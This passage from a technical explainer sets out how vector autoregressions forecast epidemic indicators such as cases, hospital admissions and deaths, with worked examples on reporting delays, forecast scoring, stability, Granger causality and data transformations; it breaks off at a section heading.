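# Vector autoregression for forecasting several epidemic indicators together, and its limits in short samples

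## What are epidemic indicators, and what does it mean to forecast them from their own past?

Epidemic forecasting means predicting the course of an outbreak over the next few weeks from the counts that health agencies publish during it. An *indicator* is one regularly reported series of these counts, such as daily positive tests, hospital admissions, patients in intensive care or deaths. A vector autoregression (VAR) is a linear statistical model that predicts several indicators together, each from the recent past of all of them. The method came from economics, and most of its epidemic applications date from the COVID-19 pandemic.

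One infection can appear in several of these series at different times. A person may test positive, enter hospital some days later and die a week or two after that, so a rise in cases should give some warning of a rise in admissions. It is much less clear whether a model can detect that warning in the little data available for a new disease.

### The four main indicators

A *case* is a person with a positive test. Cases usually rise or fall before other indicators, but their number depends on who gets tested. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) warns in *COVID-19 daily new cases* (2025) that its figure underestimates infections. Until the end of March 2022 the count included home tests that people reported online, but England now counts only laboratory-confirmed PCR tests. A fall in the series around such a change need not mean fewer people were ill.

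*Hospital admissions* count new patients per day or week. They are the main target of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects and combines forecasts from many American teams. According to *Behind the Model*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), this is because hospitals report admissions widely, the numbers are usually large enough to forecast, and managers can act on a warning by adding staff or postponing elective operations. *Deaths* are rarer than admissions and come later.

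*Intensive-care occupancy* counts the patients present rather than new arrivals. CDC's *Hospital Respiratory Data Weekly Reporting Form* calls for a snapshot of each hospital's beds on the Wednesday of each week, not a sum of the week's daily counts. Today's occupancy is yesterday's plus arrivals minus departures, so it keeps rising as long as arrivals exceed departures, even after arrivals have begun to fall.

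Ward and Johnsen (2021), in *Understanding an evolving pandemic*, estimated the delays from British patient records from January 2020 to 20 January 2021. The table gives the mean delays in days. Its rows group people by the date their symptoms began, except in the middle column, which uses admission date. Figures in brackets include a correction for outcomes that had not yet happened when the data ended.

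| Period | Infection to admission | Admission to death | Infection to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2020 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| June–August 2020 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 24.7 |
| September–November 2020 | 9.7 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| December 2020–January 2021 | 8.9 (9.7) | 9.3 (12.4) | 17.4 (22.7) |

Someone who fell ill in January and died in February is missing from the last row, which makes the uncorrected delays look too short. Correcting for this almost eliminates the apparent winter drop in the time from infection to death, though the time from admission to death still falls.

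Patients enter intensive care after hospital admission and before any death. *The impact of social and physical distancing measures on COVID-19 activity* reports that, in the UK, the median time from first symptoms was four days to hospital admission and nine days to intensive care. With an incubation period of about five days, patients enter intensive care roughly two weeks after infection.

Individual delays vary widely around the average. In the first wave, the time from infection to death had a standard deviation of almost 12 days, so a sharp peak in infections turns into a lower, broader hump in deaths. The delays also changed over time. According to *Ten months of temporal variation in the clinical journey of hospitalised patients*, the median time from symptoms to admission fell from nine days to three in about five weeks of spring 2020. *Time warping between main epidemic time series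 in epidemiological surveillance* compared the UK's published case and death series directly and found a lag that drifted over the year and reached about 18 days.

### Which date, and which version of the count

A death that occurs on Monday and is reported to the authorities on Friday can be recorded under either day. Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues (2022), in *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region*, note that deaths in the first wave peaked on 9 April 2020, while reports of deaths peaked on 22 April. A modeller who compared cases by test date with deaths by report date would mistake the reporting delay for part of the time between test and death. Counts by report date also vary over the week. Fewer deaths were reported in England on Sundays and Mondays, probably because some staff did not work at weekends.

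Dating by event avoids this, but it leaves the most recent days incomplete. On 29 June 2020 the English record showed 12, 9 and 0 deaths for the latest three days, after a week with 50 to 100 a day. The count fell because reports had yet to arrive. Seaman and colleagues describe a simple correction, which divides each recent count by the share of deaths normally reported within that time. For example, if nine deaths among people aged 75 and over have been reported after two days, and 60% are usually reported by then, the counts suggest a true figure of 15. Epidemiologists call this kind of estimation of the present *nowcasting*.

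UKHSA treats the last five days of its case series as incomplete, and CDC's *Release Notes & Frequently Asked Questions* advises caution with the last two weeks of hospital data. When UKHSA (2023) retired its pandemic dashboard and moved to event dates only, it noted that a figure published yesterday may describe events from two weeks ago or earlier. Some corrections come months later. In January 2025 the agency added about 600 cases from May to December 2024 that a technical fault had held back (UKHSA, *Retrospective COVID-19 cases added*, 2025).

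Every indicator thus has two versions. *Real-time data* are the counts as they stood on the day of the forecast, and *finalised data* are the counts after all later revisions. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the initial counts were too low and rose in the following week's data. The low counts biased the estimates made at the time downwards, so in late July the epidemic seemed to be fading faster than it was. A model that starts from the latest few values will carry such a false decline into its forecast.

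### Autoregression, with one series and then two

The simplest way to forecast a series from its own past is a first-order autoregression:

$$y_t = c + \varphi\, y_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is today's value, say hospital admissions, and $y_{t-1}$ is yesterday's. The modeller estimates the constant $c$ and the weight $\varphi$ from the record, usually by least squares, which picks the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors. The last term, $e_t$, is the *innovation*, the part of today's value that cannot be predicted from yesterday's.

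Suppose that $c$ is 20 and $\varphi$ is 0.8, and that a hospital admitted 150 patients today. The forecast for tomorrow is 20 + 0.8 × 150 = 140. The forecast for the day after uses 140 in place of tomorrow's unknown figure, which gives 20 + 0.8 × 140 = 132. Repeating this step brings the forecast down towards 100, the level at which the equation predicts no further change.

This series is *stationary*: its mean, variance and pattern of correlation over time do not change. Admissions that scatter around 100 a day, year after year, would be an example. Epidemic counts are rarely stationary. The median number of daily COVID-19 admissions in the UK was 162 in the summer of 2020 and 2,529 in the following December and January, according to Ward and Johnsen. With $\varphi$ above 1 the equation can describe growth, but then its forecasts grow forever, so modellers usually transform the counts before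 fitting a model.

A second series can be added to the equation for admissions as one more term, yesterday's cases multiplied by a weight called a *cross-lag coefficient*. If cases have just jumped while admissions are still flat, the one-series model cannot predict a rise, but the larger equation can if the weight is positive. Forecasting admissions for the day after tomorrow requires tomorrow's cases, which are also unknown, so cases need their own equation, with past cases and past admissions on its right-hand side. The two equations together are a vector autoregression (VAR). *Vector Autoregressions* (Stock and Watson, 2001) describes the general form as a linear model with as many equations as variables.

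One daily lag is too few for COVID-19, because days pass between a positive test and a hospital admission, and real models use more. A cross-lag coefficient doesn't prove that one indicator causes another. Positive tests can help predict hospital admissions without causing them, because infection leads to both and the test tends to come first.

### Where the method came from

The economist Christopher Sims proposed VARs for macroeconomics in 1980, in what Princeton University's *Christopher Sims* (2026) calls his best-known paper. Economists at the time made forecasts with large systems of equations, sometimes hundreds, and each equation left out most of the variables. To justify these omissions, they had to assume in advance which variables drove which.

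Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, called these assumptions "incredible". One example is the assumption that the temperature in Brazil affects the supply of coffee but not American demand for it. Sims pointed out that Americans who read about a Brazilian frost may stock up before the price rises, in which case the weather belongs in the demand equation too. One leading model of the American economy treated more than 90 variables as coming from outside the system, many of them, Sims thought, by default. Some would have taken too much work to explain, and others were policy variables, which themselves respond to the economy.

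He proposed instead to include past values of every variable in every equation, and to restrict little except the number of lags. He tried this on six quarterly series, including money, wages and unemployment, for the United States and West Germany. A VAR can appeal to epidemiologists because it needs only a list of series, whereas a transmission model, the main alternative, needs a description of how people infect one another and how the illness progresses. But a VAR estimates every coefficient from the data, and the number of coefficients grows quickly as series are added.

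### Making a forecast and scoring it

The *forecast origin* is the date a forecast is made, and the *horizon* is the time from the origin to the date being forecast. A forecast made on 1 December for 15 December has a horizon of 14 days.

*Training data* are the values used to fit the model, and *test data* are later values kept aside to judge it. With 300 days of admissions, one might fit on the first 240 and test on the last 60. Forecasters often move the origin forward in steps instead. Stock and Watson estimated their model on data up to one quarter, made a forecast, added the next quarter, estimated again, and continued to the end of the record. Every forecast was then *out-of-sample*, meaning it was judged on values that were not used to fit the model behind it.

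The separation guards against *overfitting*, which means fitting chance features of the training data in a way that makes predictions of new data worse. A model with 40 coefficients and 50 days of data can match almost every rise and fall in those 50 days and still predict the 51st badly.

The simplest score for forecasts is the *mean absolute error*, the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If the forecasts are 100, 120 and 90 admissions and the outcomes are 110, 115 and 105, the absolute errors are 10, 5 and 15, and their mean is 10.

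That score ignores how sure the forecaster was. Teams in the Forecast Hub submit a whole distribution in the form of 23 quantiles, which amount to a median and 11 intervals around it. The usual score for such a forecast is the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting with wastewater data, calls the field's de facto standard. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it up from single intervals. Take an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Its score is

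$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term charges for width and the other two for missing the outcome, with a heavier charge for an interval that promised more certainty. The WIS combines $N$ such intervals with the error of the median $m$:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{N+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

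A lower WIS is better. If a forecast has a median of 100 admissions and a single 80% interval from 80 to 130, its WIS is 6.7 when 110 patients are admitted and 33.3 when 150 are. The WIS of a forecast with only a median is its absolute error.

When all the forecasts miss badly, the choice of score can change which one ranks best. Bracher and colleagues compare a vague forecast centred on 60 with a sharper one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The vague forecast does better on the logarithmic score, an older measure that depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome. Under the weighted interval score (WIS), the sharper forecast ranks higher because it came closer, which is arguably what a hospital planner would want.

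A forecast test that uses the wrong version of the data is unreliable, whatever score it uses. Aygün and colleagues reported that an AI system for writing forecasting software beat the Hub's combined forecast of American COVID-19 admissions in 2024/25, with a mean WIS 11% lower. Their system used finalised data, while the Hub's teams had only the real-time counts. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the results by how much the last available count was later revised. In the 18% of state-weeks where the revision exceeded a quarter, the system's advantage was 31%. Where the revision was 1% or less, the system had no advantage.

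A revised version of the system topped the leader boards for three diseases when it competed in real time the following season, so the system itself was not the problem. But the episode is a good reason to check which version of the counts a model was given when reading any retrospective result, including one from a VAR.

### Why the record is usually short

A new disease starts with no past data. The 300 days from 1 March to 25 December 2020 cover the UK's first wave, its autumn wave and the opening weeks of a third. An agency that reports weekly would have about 43 values for that period.

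Daily series contain less information than their length suggests, because neighbouring days in an epidemic mostly repeat one another. Stock and Watson had only 164 quarterly values for each of their American series, but those values covered 41 years and several recessions. By contrast, 300 days of an epidemic include only two or three peaks from which to learn how admissions behave when cases change direction, and each peak comes under different restrictions and with different delays to hospital and death.

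Older diseases are easier in this respect. Bracher and colleagues expected COVID-19 deaths to be harder to predict than seasonal influenza-like illness because there is more historical data on influenza. But a familiar disease can have a new indicator. The Forecast Hub began accepting forecasts of COVID-19's share of emergency department visits only in June 2025, according to CDC, more than five years after the Hub itself began. Series can also end. Some of the data behind UKHSA's pandemic dashboard were no longer being collected by the time it closed in December 2023. A VAR can use only the dates for which it has data on every indicator, so the newest indicator limits how much of the other series it can use.

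## How does a vector autoregression forecast several indicators together?

A vector autoregression (VAR) can have any number of indicators and lags, and every equation has the same past values on its right-hand side.

### The equations

Take two series, weekly cases and weekly hospital admissions. Because raw epidemic counts are rarely stationary, let $c_t$ and $h_t$ be the changes in their logarithms from one week to the next. A log change of 0.05 means growth of about 5%. With two lags, the equations are

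$$
\begin{aligned}
c_t &= \nu_c + a^{(1)}_{cc}c_{t-1} + a^{(1)}_{ch}h_{t-1} + a^{(2)}_{cc}c_{t-2} + a^{(2)}_{ch}h_{t-2} + e_{c,t}\\
h_t &= \nu_h + a^{(1)}_{hc}c_{t-1} + a^{(1)}_{hh}h_{t-1} + a^{(2)}_{hc}c_{t-2} + a^{(2)}_{hh}h_{t-2} + e_{h,t}
\end{aligned}
$$

The cross-lag coefficient $a^{(1)}_{hc}$ is the weight of last week's case growth in the equation for admissions. For $K$ series and $p$ lags, matrices keep the notation short:

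$$y_t = \nu + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of all $K$ values at time $t$, $\nu$ is a list of constants, and each $A_i$ is a $K\times K$ table of weights. Each row of $A_i$ corresponds to the series being predicted and each column to the series whose past is used, so the diagonal entries are the weights on each series' own past and the off-diagonal entries are the cross-lags. Lütkepohl's *Vector autoregressive models* also allows for a trend and seasonal terms beside the constant. In daily data, the seasonal terms could include one for each day of the week.

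The equation for this week's admissions uses cases only from earlier weeks, so any link within the same week goes into the innovations $e_t$. The model assumes that these have mean zero, are uncorrelated across weeks, and have a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each series' innovation, and the other entries measure how much two series depart from their forecasts in the same direction in the same week, as cases and admissions might when a public holiday delays reports of both.

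### Estimating the weights

Ordinary least squares can estimate each equation separately. The 43 weekly counts that an agency might have after 300 days give 42 growth rates, and a model with one lag uses up the first of them, which leaves $T = 41$ usable weeks. The modeller regresses the 41 values of admissions growth on a constant and the previous week's two growth rates, then does the same for cases. If $Z_{t-1}$ stacks the constant and all the lagged values, one formula covers every equation:

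$$\hat B = \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t Z_{t-1}'\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_{t-1}Z_{t-1}'\Big)^{-1}$$

The matrix $\hat B$ contains the estimated constants and weights. The residuals, $\hat e_t$, are the differences between the actual and fitted values, and the average of $\hat e_t \hat e_t'$ over the sample estimates $\Sigma$. Lütkepohl notes that if the innovations are normally distributed, least squares gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed data most probable.

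### A forecast by hand

Suppose that the weights are known and that the constants are zero:

$$c_t = 0.8\,c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = 0.3\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,c_{t-1}$$

The forecasts omit the innovations because their expected future value is zero. Cases have just grown by 0.20 in logs, about 22%, while admissions have grown by 0.05, to 100 a week. Next week's forecast for admissions growth is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.115. The forecast for the week after needs next week's case growth, which is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 from the first equation, so admissions growth is forecast at 0.3 × 0.115 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.1145. The table extends the forecasts to a third week, and its last two columns show the same calculation with the cross-lag coefficient set to zero.

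| Weeks ahead | Case growth | Admissions growth | Admissions | Admissions growth, no cross-lag | Admissions, no cross-lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 100 | 0.050 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 112 | 0.015 | 101.5 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.1145 | 126 | 0.0045 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 139 | 0.0014 | 102.1 |

The three growth rates add up to 0.328, and $e^{0.328}$ is 1.39, so 100 weekly admissions become about 139, whereas they would barely change without the cross-lag.

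That comparison puts the single-series model at a slight disadvantage. A modeller who had only the admissions record would estimate a new weight from it, and that weight would be above 0.3 because past admissions growth partly stands in for the missing case data. If the innovations in the two series are independent and equally variable, the weight in a very long record would be about 0.61, and the three-week forecast would be 106. But with no constant, any weight between 0 and 1 makes next week's growth smaller than this week's, so only the cross-lag can make admissions growth speed up in this example.

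### Stability

Case growth shrinks by a fifth each week in these forecasts, and admissions growth eventually shrinks with it. A VAR is *stable* if the effect of any innovation dies away like this. To check a model with several lags, one first rewrites it as a model with a single lag by stacking the current and earlier values, which gives the *companion form*. For two lags it is

$$
\begin{bmatrix} y_t \\ y_{t-1} \end{bmatrix} =
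\begin{bmatrix} \nu \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} +
\begin{bmatrix} A_1 & A_2 \\ I & 0 \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} y_{t-1} \\ y_{t-2} \end{bmatrix} +
\begin{bmatrix} e_t \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}
$$

The second row only sets $y_{t-1}$ equal to itself. Each further step ahead multiplies the stacked values by the same large matrix, so the long-run behaviour depends on that matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which repeated multiplication stretches or shrinks its input. The model is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the effects of some innovations never fade, and the series wander like a random walk. If any eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value, the forecasts grow without limit.

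The eigenvalues in the example are 0.8 and 0.3, so the model is stable. A model can be unstable even when every weight is below 1. If past admissions growth also entered the equation for cases, with a weight of 0.4, all four weights would still be below 1, but the larger eigenvalue would be 1.06 because growth in each series would raise later growth in the other.

Because the model is stable, its forecast growth rates return to their average, which is zero in the example, so admissions level off at about 209 a week. The example has no constants or negative weights, so when both series are growing it can't forecast a decline, and therefore can't predict a peak. A VAR with more lags can predict one if some of its weights are negative, but it has to estimate those weights from the few peaks in the record.

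### How uncertainty builds up

The error of a one-step forecast is just the next innovation. A two-step forecast has a new innovation of its own, plus what remains of the first one after it has passed through the equations. With one lag and known weights, the covariance matrix of the errors $s$ steps ahead is

$$V_s = \Sigma + A\Sigma A' + A^2\Sigma (A^2)' + \dots + A^{s-1}\Sigma (A^{s-1})'$$

With more lags, the top-left $K\times K$ block of each power of the companion matrix takes the place of $A^j$.

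These blocks also give the *impulse response*, which is how an innovation in one series spreads to the others. If case growth is 0.10 above its forecast, the example's forecasts of admissions growth rise by 0.050 one week later, 0.055 after two weeks and 0.049 after three. Lütkepohl cautions that an isolated impulse may be unrealistic, since innovations in different series tend to occur together.

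Suppose the two innovations are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. The forecast error for admissions growth then has a standard deviation of 0.100 after one week, 0.116 after two and 0.128 after three, and it never exceeds 0.153. But hospitals need to know the number of patients, which depends on the sum of the growth rates. The standard deviation of the error in that sum rises faster, from 0.100 to 0.171 to 0.244, and grows without limit. If the innovations are normal, the 80% interval for weekly admissions is 99 to 128 after one week and 101 to 190 after three. Innovations in cases contribute nothing to the error in the sum in the first week, but account for about 23% of its variance by the third.

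Real intervals should be wider still, because the weights are estimates with errors of their own.

### Iterated and direct forecasts

The hand calculation produced an *iterated* forecast, which uses a one-step model repeatedly and feeds each prediction back in to make the next. A *direct* forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon. To forecast admissions three weeks ahead, the modeller would regress the three-week log change in admissions on the case and admissions growth known at the start. If the example's equations are exactly right, fitting this regression to a long record would give weights of 1.535 on case growth and 0.417 on admissions growth. The forecast would then be 1.535 × 0.20 + 0.417 × 0.05 = 0.328, the same as the iterated forecast.

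The two methods differ when the record is short or the model is wrong. Iteration makes fuller use of the data, but it repeats any mistake in the one-step model. Suppose admissions respond to cases seven days earlier, and a modeller fits a daily VAR with only three lags. The one-step equation omits the seven-day effect, so iterating it gives a poor forecast for next week. A direct regression of admissions on cases seven days earlier would capture the effect.

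As Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010) point out in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, direct regressions also don't require forecasts of every other series in the model. However, their observations overlap. The example's 43 weekly counts give 39 three-week changes to regress on earlier growth, but only 13 of them have no weeks in common. Neighbouring errors are therefore correlated, and the estimates are less precise than they would be with 39 separate observations.

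In *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004) compared the two methods on 171 monthly American economic series from 1959 to 2002, with horizons from three months to two years. Iterated forecasts usually had smaller errors than direct forecasts, by a modest margin that grew with the horizon. At two years, direct forecasts had a mean squared error more than 20% higher in at least a tenth of the series. Much of the theoretical literature had favoured direct forecasts, on the grounds that a simple model is unlikely to be exactly right.

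The exceptions were wages, prices and money, and they fit the theory. For these series, direct forecasts a year ahead had a mean squared error 13% lower on average than iterated forecasts when both used four lags. The advantage disappeared with 12 lags, which suggests that the four-lag model had left out something important. Marcellino and colleagues also fitted two-series VARs to 2,000 pairs of series and found a similar pattern. In pairs without wages, prices or money, iterated forecasts did better for about three-quarters of the series.

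This result is hard to apply to epidemics. Most of those economic models had about 20 years of monthly data before their first forecast, and even the shortest record had 120 observations. A shorter record should favour iteration even more, because the direct method's weakness is imprecise estimates. But the delays between infection, admission and death changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a VAR with fixed weights is certainly wrong to some degree, which favours direct forecasts.

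Forecasters can also use the data to choose between the methods. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (González-Casasús and Schorfheide, 2025) derives a score that estimates the forecast error at a given horizon, and uses it to choose the method, the number of lags and the amount of shrinkage. In the paper's simulations, choosing this way did only slightly worse than a standard Bayesian VAR when the model was right, and substantially better when it was wrong. However, the score relies on large-sample approximations, which may be inaccurate with only a few dozen weeks of data.

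### Two meanings of "joint"

A VAR links its indicators through the cross-lags and the correlation between their innovations. Only the cross-lags change the central forecast when every series is up to date, although people describe both links as joint modelling.

One might expect the correlation to improve the estimates at least. If cases and admissions tend to miss their forecasts together, the errors in one equation seem to carry information about the other. Generalised least squares is a method that uses such correlations, and the economist Arnold Zellner adapted it to systems of equations in 1962. Let $X$ be the table of regressors, the same for every equation, and let $y$ stack the observations of all $K$ series. The symbol $\otimes$ arranges copies of one matrix into a larger one, with a block for each pair of equations. The generalised estimator is then

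$$\hat\beta = \big(\Sigma^{-1}\otimes X'X\big)^{-1}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\otimes X'\big)\,y = \big(I_K\otimes (X'X)^{-1}X'\big)\,y$$

The covariance matrix cancels, leaving ordinary least squares applied to each equation separately. Least squares already makes the residuals of the admissions equation uncorrelated, within the sample, with every regressor in the system, so the cases equation has no additional regressor that could help estimate the admissions equation.

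Fitting the equations one by one and ignoring $\Sigma$ therefore gives exactly the same point forecasts as estimating the whole system at once, provided every equation has the same regressors. If a modeller drops some lags from some equations, which gives what Lütkepohl calls a subset VAR, other methods may be more efficient than least squares, and the error correlation can then affect the weights.

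It can also help when one series arrives before another. Suppose this week's cases have been published but this week's admissions have not, and the innovations have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. If case growth was 0.10 above its forecast, the best estimate of this week's admissions growth rises by 0.05.

The correlation between forecast errors matters most for the probability that several things go wrong together. Suppose a hospital's general wards and its intensive care unit each have a 10% chance of running out of beds next week. The chance that both run out is 1% if the forecast errors are independent. If the errors are normally distributed, it is about 3% with a correlation of 0.5 and almost 6% with a correlation of 0.8. A manager can't work out which figure is right from two separate forecasts, even if each is perfectly calibrated, but the figure affects whether one unit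 can count on taking the other's overflow.

Correlation can even widen the interval for a single indicator. In the worked example, innovations in cases affect admissions a week later through the cross-lag. If they are positively correlated with innovations in admissions, the two errors tend to add up. A correlation of 0.5 widens the 80% interval for admissions three weeks ahead from 101–190 to 96–200.

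### Granger causality

Cases *Granger-cause* admissions if adding past cases to the other information in the model, including past admissions, improves the forecast of admissions. The economist Clive Granger proposed the idea in 1969, and despite its name, it concerns only prediction. In a two-series VAR, cases do not Granger-cause admissions if and only if all $p$ weights on past cases in the admissions equation are zero.

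The usual test fits the admissions equation twice, with and without past cases, and compares the sums of squared residuals:

$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{SSR}_{\text{without}} - \mathrm{SSR}_{\text{with}})/p}{\mathrm{SSR}_{\text{with}}/(T-2p-1)}$$

The numerator is the improvement in fit per added weight, and the denominator is the variance that remains unexplained. A large $F$ is evidence that at least one of those weights isn't zero. But the test is in-sample, since it uses the same weeks to estimate the weights and to evaluate them.

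Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, checked whether Granger causality tests identify useful predictors. They tried up to 43 candidate variables in each of seven rich countries, with data from 1959 to 1999. They concluded that a significant Granger statistic "contains little or no information" about whether a variable had been a reliable predictor. Many of the relationships were real for a time and then changed.

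A significance test can favor a predictor that makes forecasts worse, even when the relationships between indicators are stable. Clark and McCracken (2009, *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*) consider a predictor whose true weight is small but not zero. Omitting it biases the forecast, but including it adds noise because the forecaster has to estimate its weight. In their simplest case, a one-step forecast with one extra predictor, the two effects balance when the true weight is one standard error from zero. If the weight is smaller, including the predictor makes forecasts worse on average. Clark and McCracken therefore propose a stricter threshold. At the 10% level, the test statistic must exceed 5.217 instead of the usual 2.706, so the estimate must be about 2.3 standard errors from zero rather than 1.6.

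In *Insample or Outofsample Tests of Predictability*, Inoue and Kilian argue that in-sample tests find predictability more often than out-of-sample tests because they have more statistical power, and that neither data mining nor unstable relationships plausibly explain the difference. That is a good reason not to dismiss a significant in-sample result as spurious when an out-of-sample test fails to confirm it. But such a result doesn't help a forecaster much, because a weight can differ from zero and still be too small or too poorly estimated to be worth including. *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* (2023) argues that out-of-sample comparisons are also closer to Granger's original idea.

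The direct way to check whether cases help forecast hospital admissions is to compare out-of-sample errors with and without cases in the model, at the horizon the hospital needs. The $F$-test can't replace this comparison, because it measures fit one step ahead, averaged over the whole record. The delay to admission shortened quickly in the UK in spring 2020, so a daily model fitted across those weeks could show a highly significant effect of cases at a lag that no longer applied by the time the model was used to forecast.

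## What has to be done to epidemic counts before the model can be fitted?

The worked examples above used weekly changes in logarithms because raw counts are rarely stationary. Raw counts also violate the assumption that the innovations have the same variance over time. Infected people infect others, so an epidemic grows by a percentage rather than a fixed number, and the errors grow with the counts. A 10% error is 10 patients when there are 100 and 1,000 when there are 10,000, so least squares on raw counts mostly fits the few weeks around the peak.

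Reporting adds two more problems. Agencies record fewer events at weekends, and a small region can go for weeks without a single death.

### Logarithms and roots

Taking logarithms of the counts turns growth at a constant percentage into a straight line. A rise from 100 to 110 patients adds 0.095 to the natural logarithm, and so does a rise from 1,000 to 1,100. A cross-lag coefficient of 0.5 from cases to admissions then means that a 10% rise in cases raises the forecast of admissions by about 5%, whatever the size of the epidemic. If testing finds a steady third of infections, the logarithm of cases is too low by a constant amount, which the model's intercept absorbs.

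Whether the logarithm also evens out the errors depends on how fast they grow. Suppose that the standard deviation of a count is proportional to its mean raised to the power $\beta$. The count raised to the power $1-\beta$ then has a roughly constant standard deviation, and the logarithm takes over when $\beta$ is 1. Counts of independent events have a $\beta$ of ½, which calls for a square root, and a $\beta$ of ¾ calls for a fourth root. The Box–Cox transformation, from 1964, puts all of these into one family:

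$$y^{(\lambda)} = \begin{cases} (y^\lambda - 1)/\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \neq 0\\ \log y & \text{if } \lambda = 0\end{cases}$$

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, estimated $\beta$ from the errors of a combined forecast of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. Their estimates of 0.83 to 0.89 imply a $\lambda$ of 0.11 to 0.17, about halfway between the logarithm and the fourth root.

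In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (2023), Reich, Wang and colleagues took fourth roots of cases and admissions before fitting VARs for Massachusetts and California. The system for forecasting American influenza admissions described in *Flusion* (2024) divides by population, takes the fourth root and then rescales each series to a similar range. Rescaling does not change the forecasts of a least-squares VAR, because the weights adjust to compensate, but it can change them if the method penalises large weights.

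Exponential growth becomes a straight line when you take logarithms, but it still curves upward after a fourth-root transformation. A count that goes from 16 to 256 to 4,096 has fourth roots of 2, 4 and 8, while its natural logarithm rises by 2.77 each time. The advantage of the fourth root is that it can be applied to zero counts, which have no logarithm. A common solution is to add 1 to the counts before taking logarithms, as *Forecasting influenza hospital admissions within English sub-regions using hierarchical generalised additive models* (2023) does before fitting an ARIMA model, a single-series autoregression that also allows for differencing and past forecast errors. Bosse and colleagues give the rule of thumb that adding a constant $a$ makes little difference to the logarithm of counts above $5a$.

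At low counts, all of these transformations exaggerate small changes. After adding 1 and taking logs, a rise from 0 to 1 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 201. With the fourth root it counts as much as a rise from 100 to 300, but with the square root it counts only as much as a rise from 100 to 121. This is probably why *Phenomenological forecasting of disease incidence using heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (2017) uses the square root for weekly dengue counts from San Juan, after an earlier version of the same model used the logarithm.

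All these transformations discard some information. On a log scale, a 20% error counts the same in a summer week with 5 patients as in a winter week with 500, though a hospital would hardly notice an error of one patient. Converting the forecast back to patient numbers also turns a mean into a median, because exponentiating the mean of a log forecast gives the median number of patients. The mean number is higher, by about 3% for the three-week forecast worked out earlier, which has an error of 0.244 in logs.

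*Data modelling recipes for SARS-CoV-2 wastewater-based epidemiology* (2022), which tries the Box–Cox transformation on data from Vienna, notes that statisticians still debate whether it is useful. Because there are so many possible transformations, a modeller can easily try them all and keep the one that makes the model look best. In *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) advise basing the choice on prior knowledge of the infection process instead.

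### Differencing and the days of the week

The mean of a growing count still changes over time after taking logs, and differencing removes that change. Daily data can be differenced in three ways, and Reich and colleagues tried all of them. Suppose an epidemic grows by 0.03 a day in logs, and each day's figure also contains independent reporting noise with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Series | Formula | Average value | Noise |
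|---|---|---|---|
| Undifferenced | $y_t$ | keeps rising | 0.10 |
| Daily change | $y_t-y_{t-1}$ | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Weekly change | $y_t-y_{t-7}$ | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Both | $(y_t-y_{t-1})-(y_{t-7}-y_{t-8})$ | 0 | 0.20 |

In the daily change, growth is small relative to the noise, and the weekday pattern remains. The weekly change compares each day with the same day a week earlier, which cancels a stable weekday pattern, and it contains seven days of growth for the same amount of noise. However, neighbouring weekly changes share six of their seven daily changes, so they are strongly correlated for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. Taking the daily change of the weekly change removes steady growth and leaves only changes in the growth rate. One faulty count then distorts four values of the new series, spread over nine days.

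Day-of-week terms are an alternative to weekly differencing. They add six coefficients to each equation, one for each day of the week except a reference day. On a log scale, this assumes that Sunday's count, for example, is always the same percentage below Thursday's. Day-of-week terms keep the most recent daily movement but become inaccurate if reporting habits change. In a model of daily changes, they can also add up to an unintended trend. *Real Time Forecasting of Covid-19 Intensive Care Units demand* (Berta, Lovaglio and colleagues, 2020) describes preventing this by subtracting 1/7 from each day-of-week indicator so that its values sum to zero over a week.

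Modellers can also sum daily counts into weekly totals, which leaves a seventh as many observations, or take a seven-day moving average. A centred average uses the three days after each date, so in a retrospective test it gives the model information from after the forecast origin, as Mellor and colleagues warn. An average of the last seven days avoids this but describes the situation about three days ago. Any smoothing also distorts the choice of lags.

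### Runs of zeros

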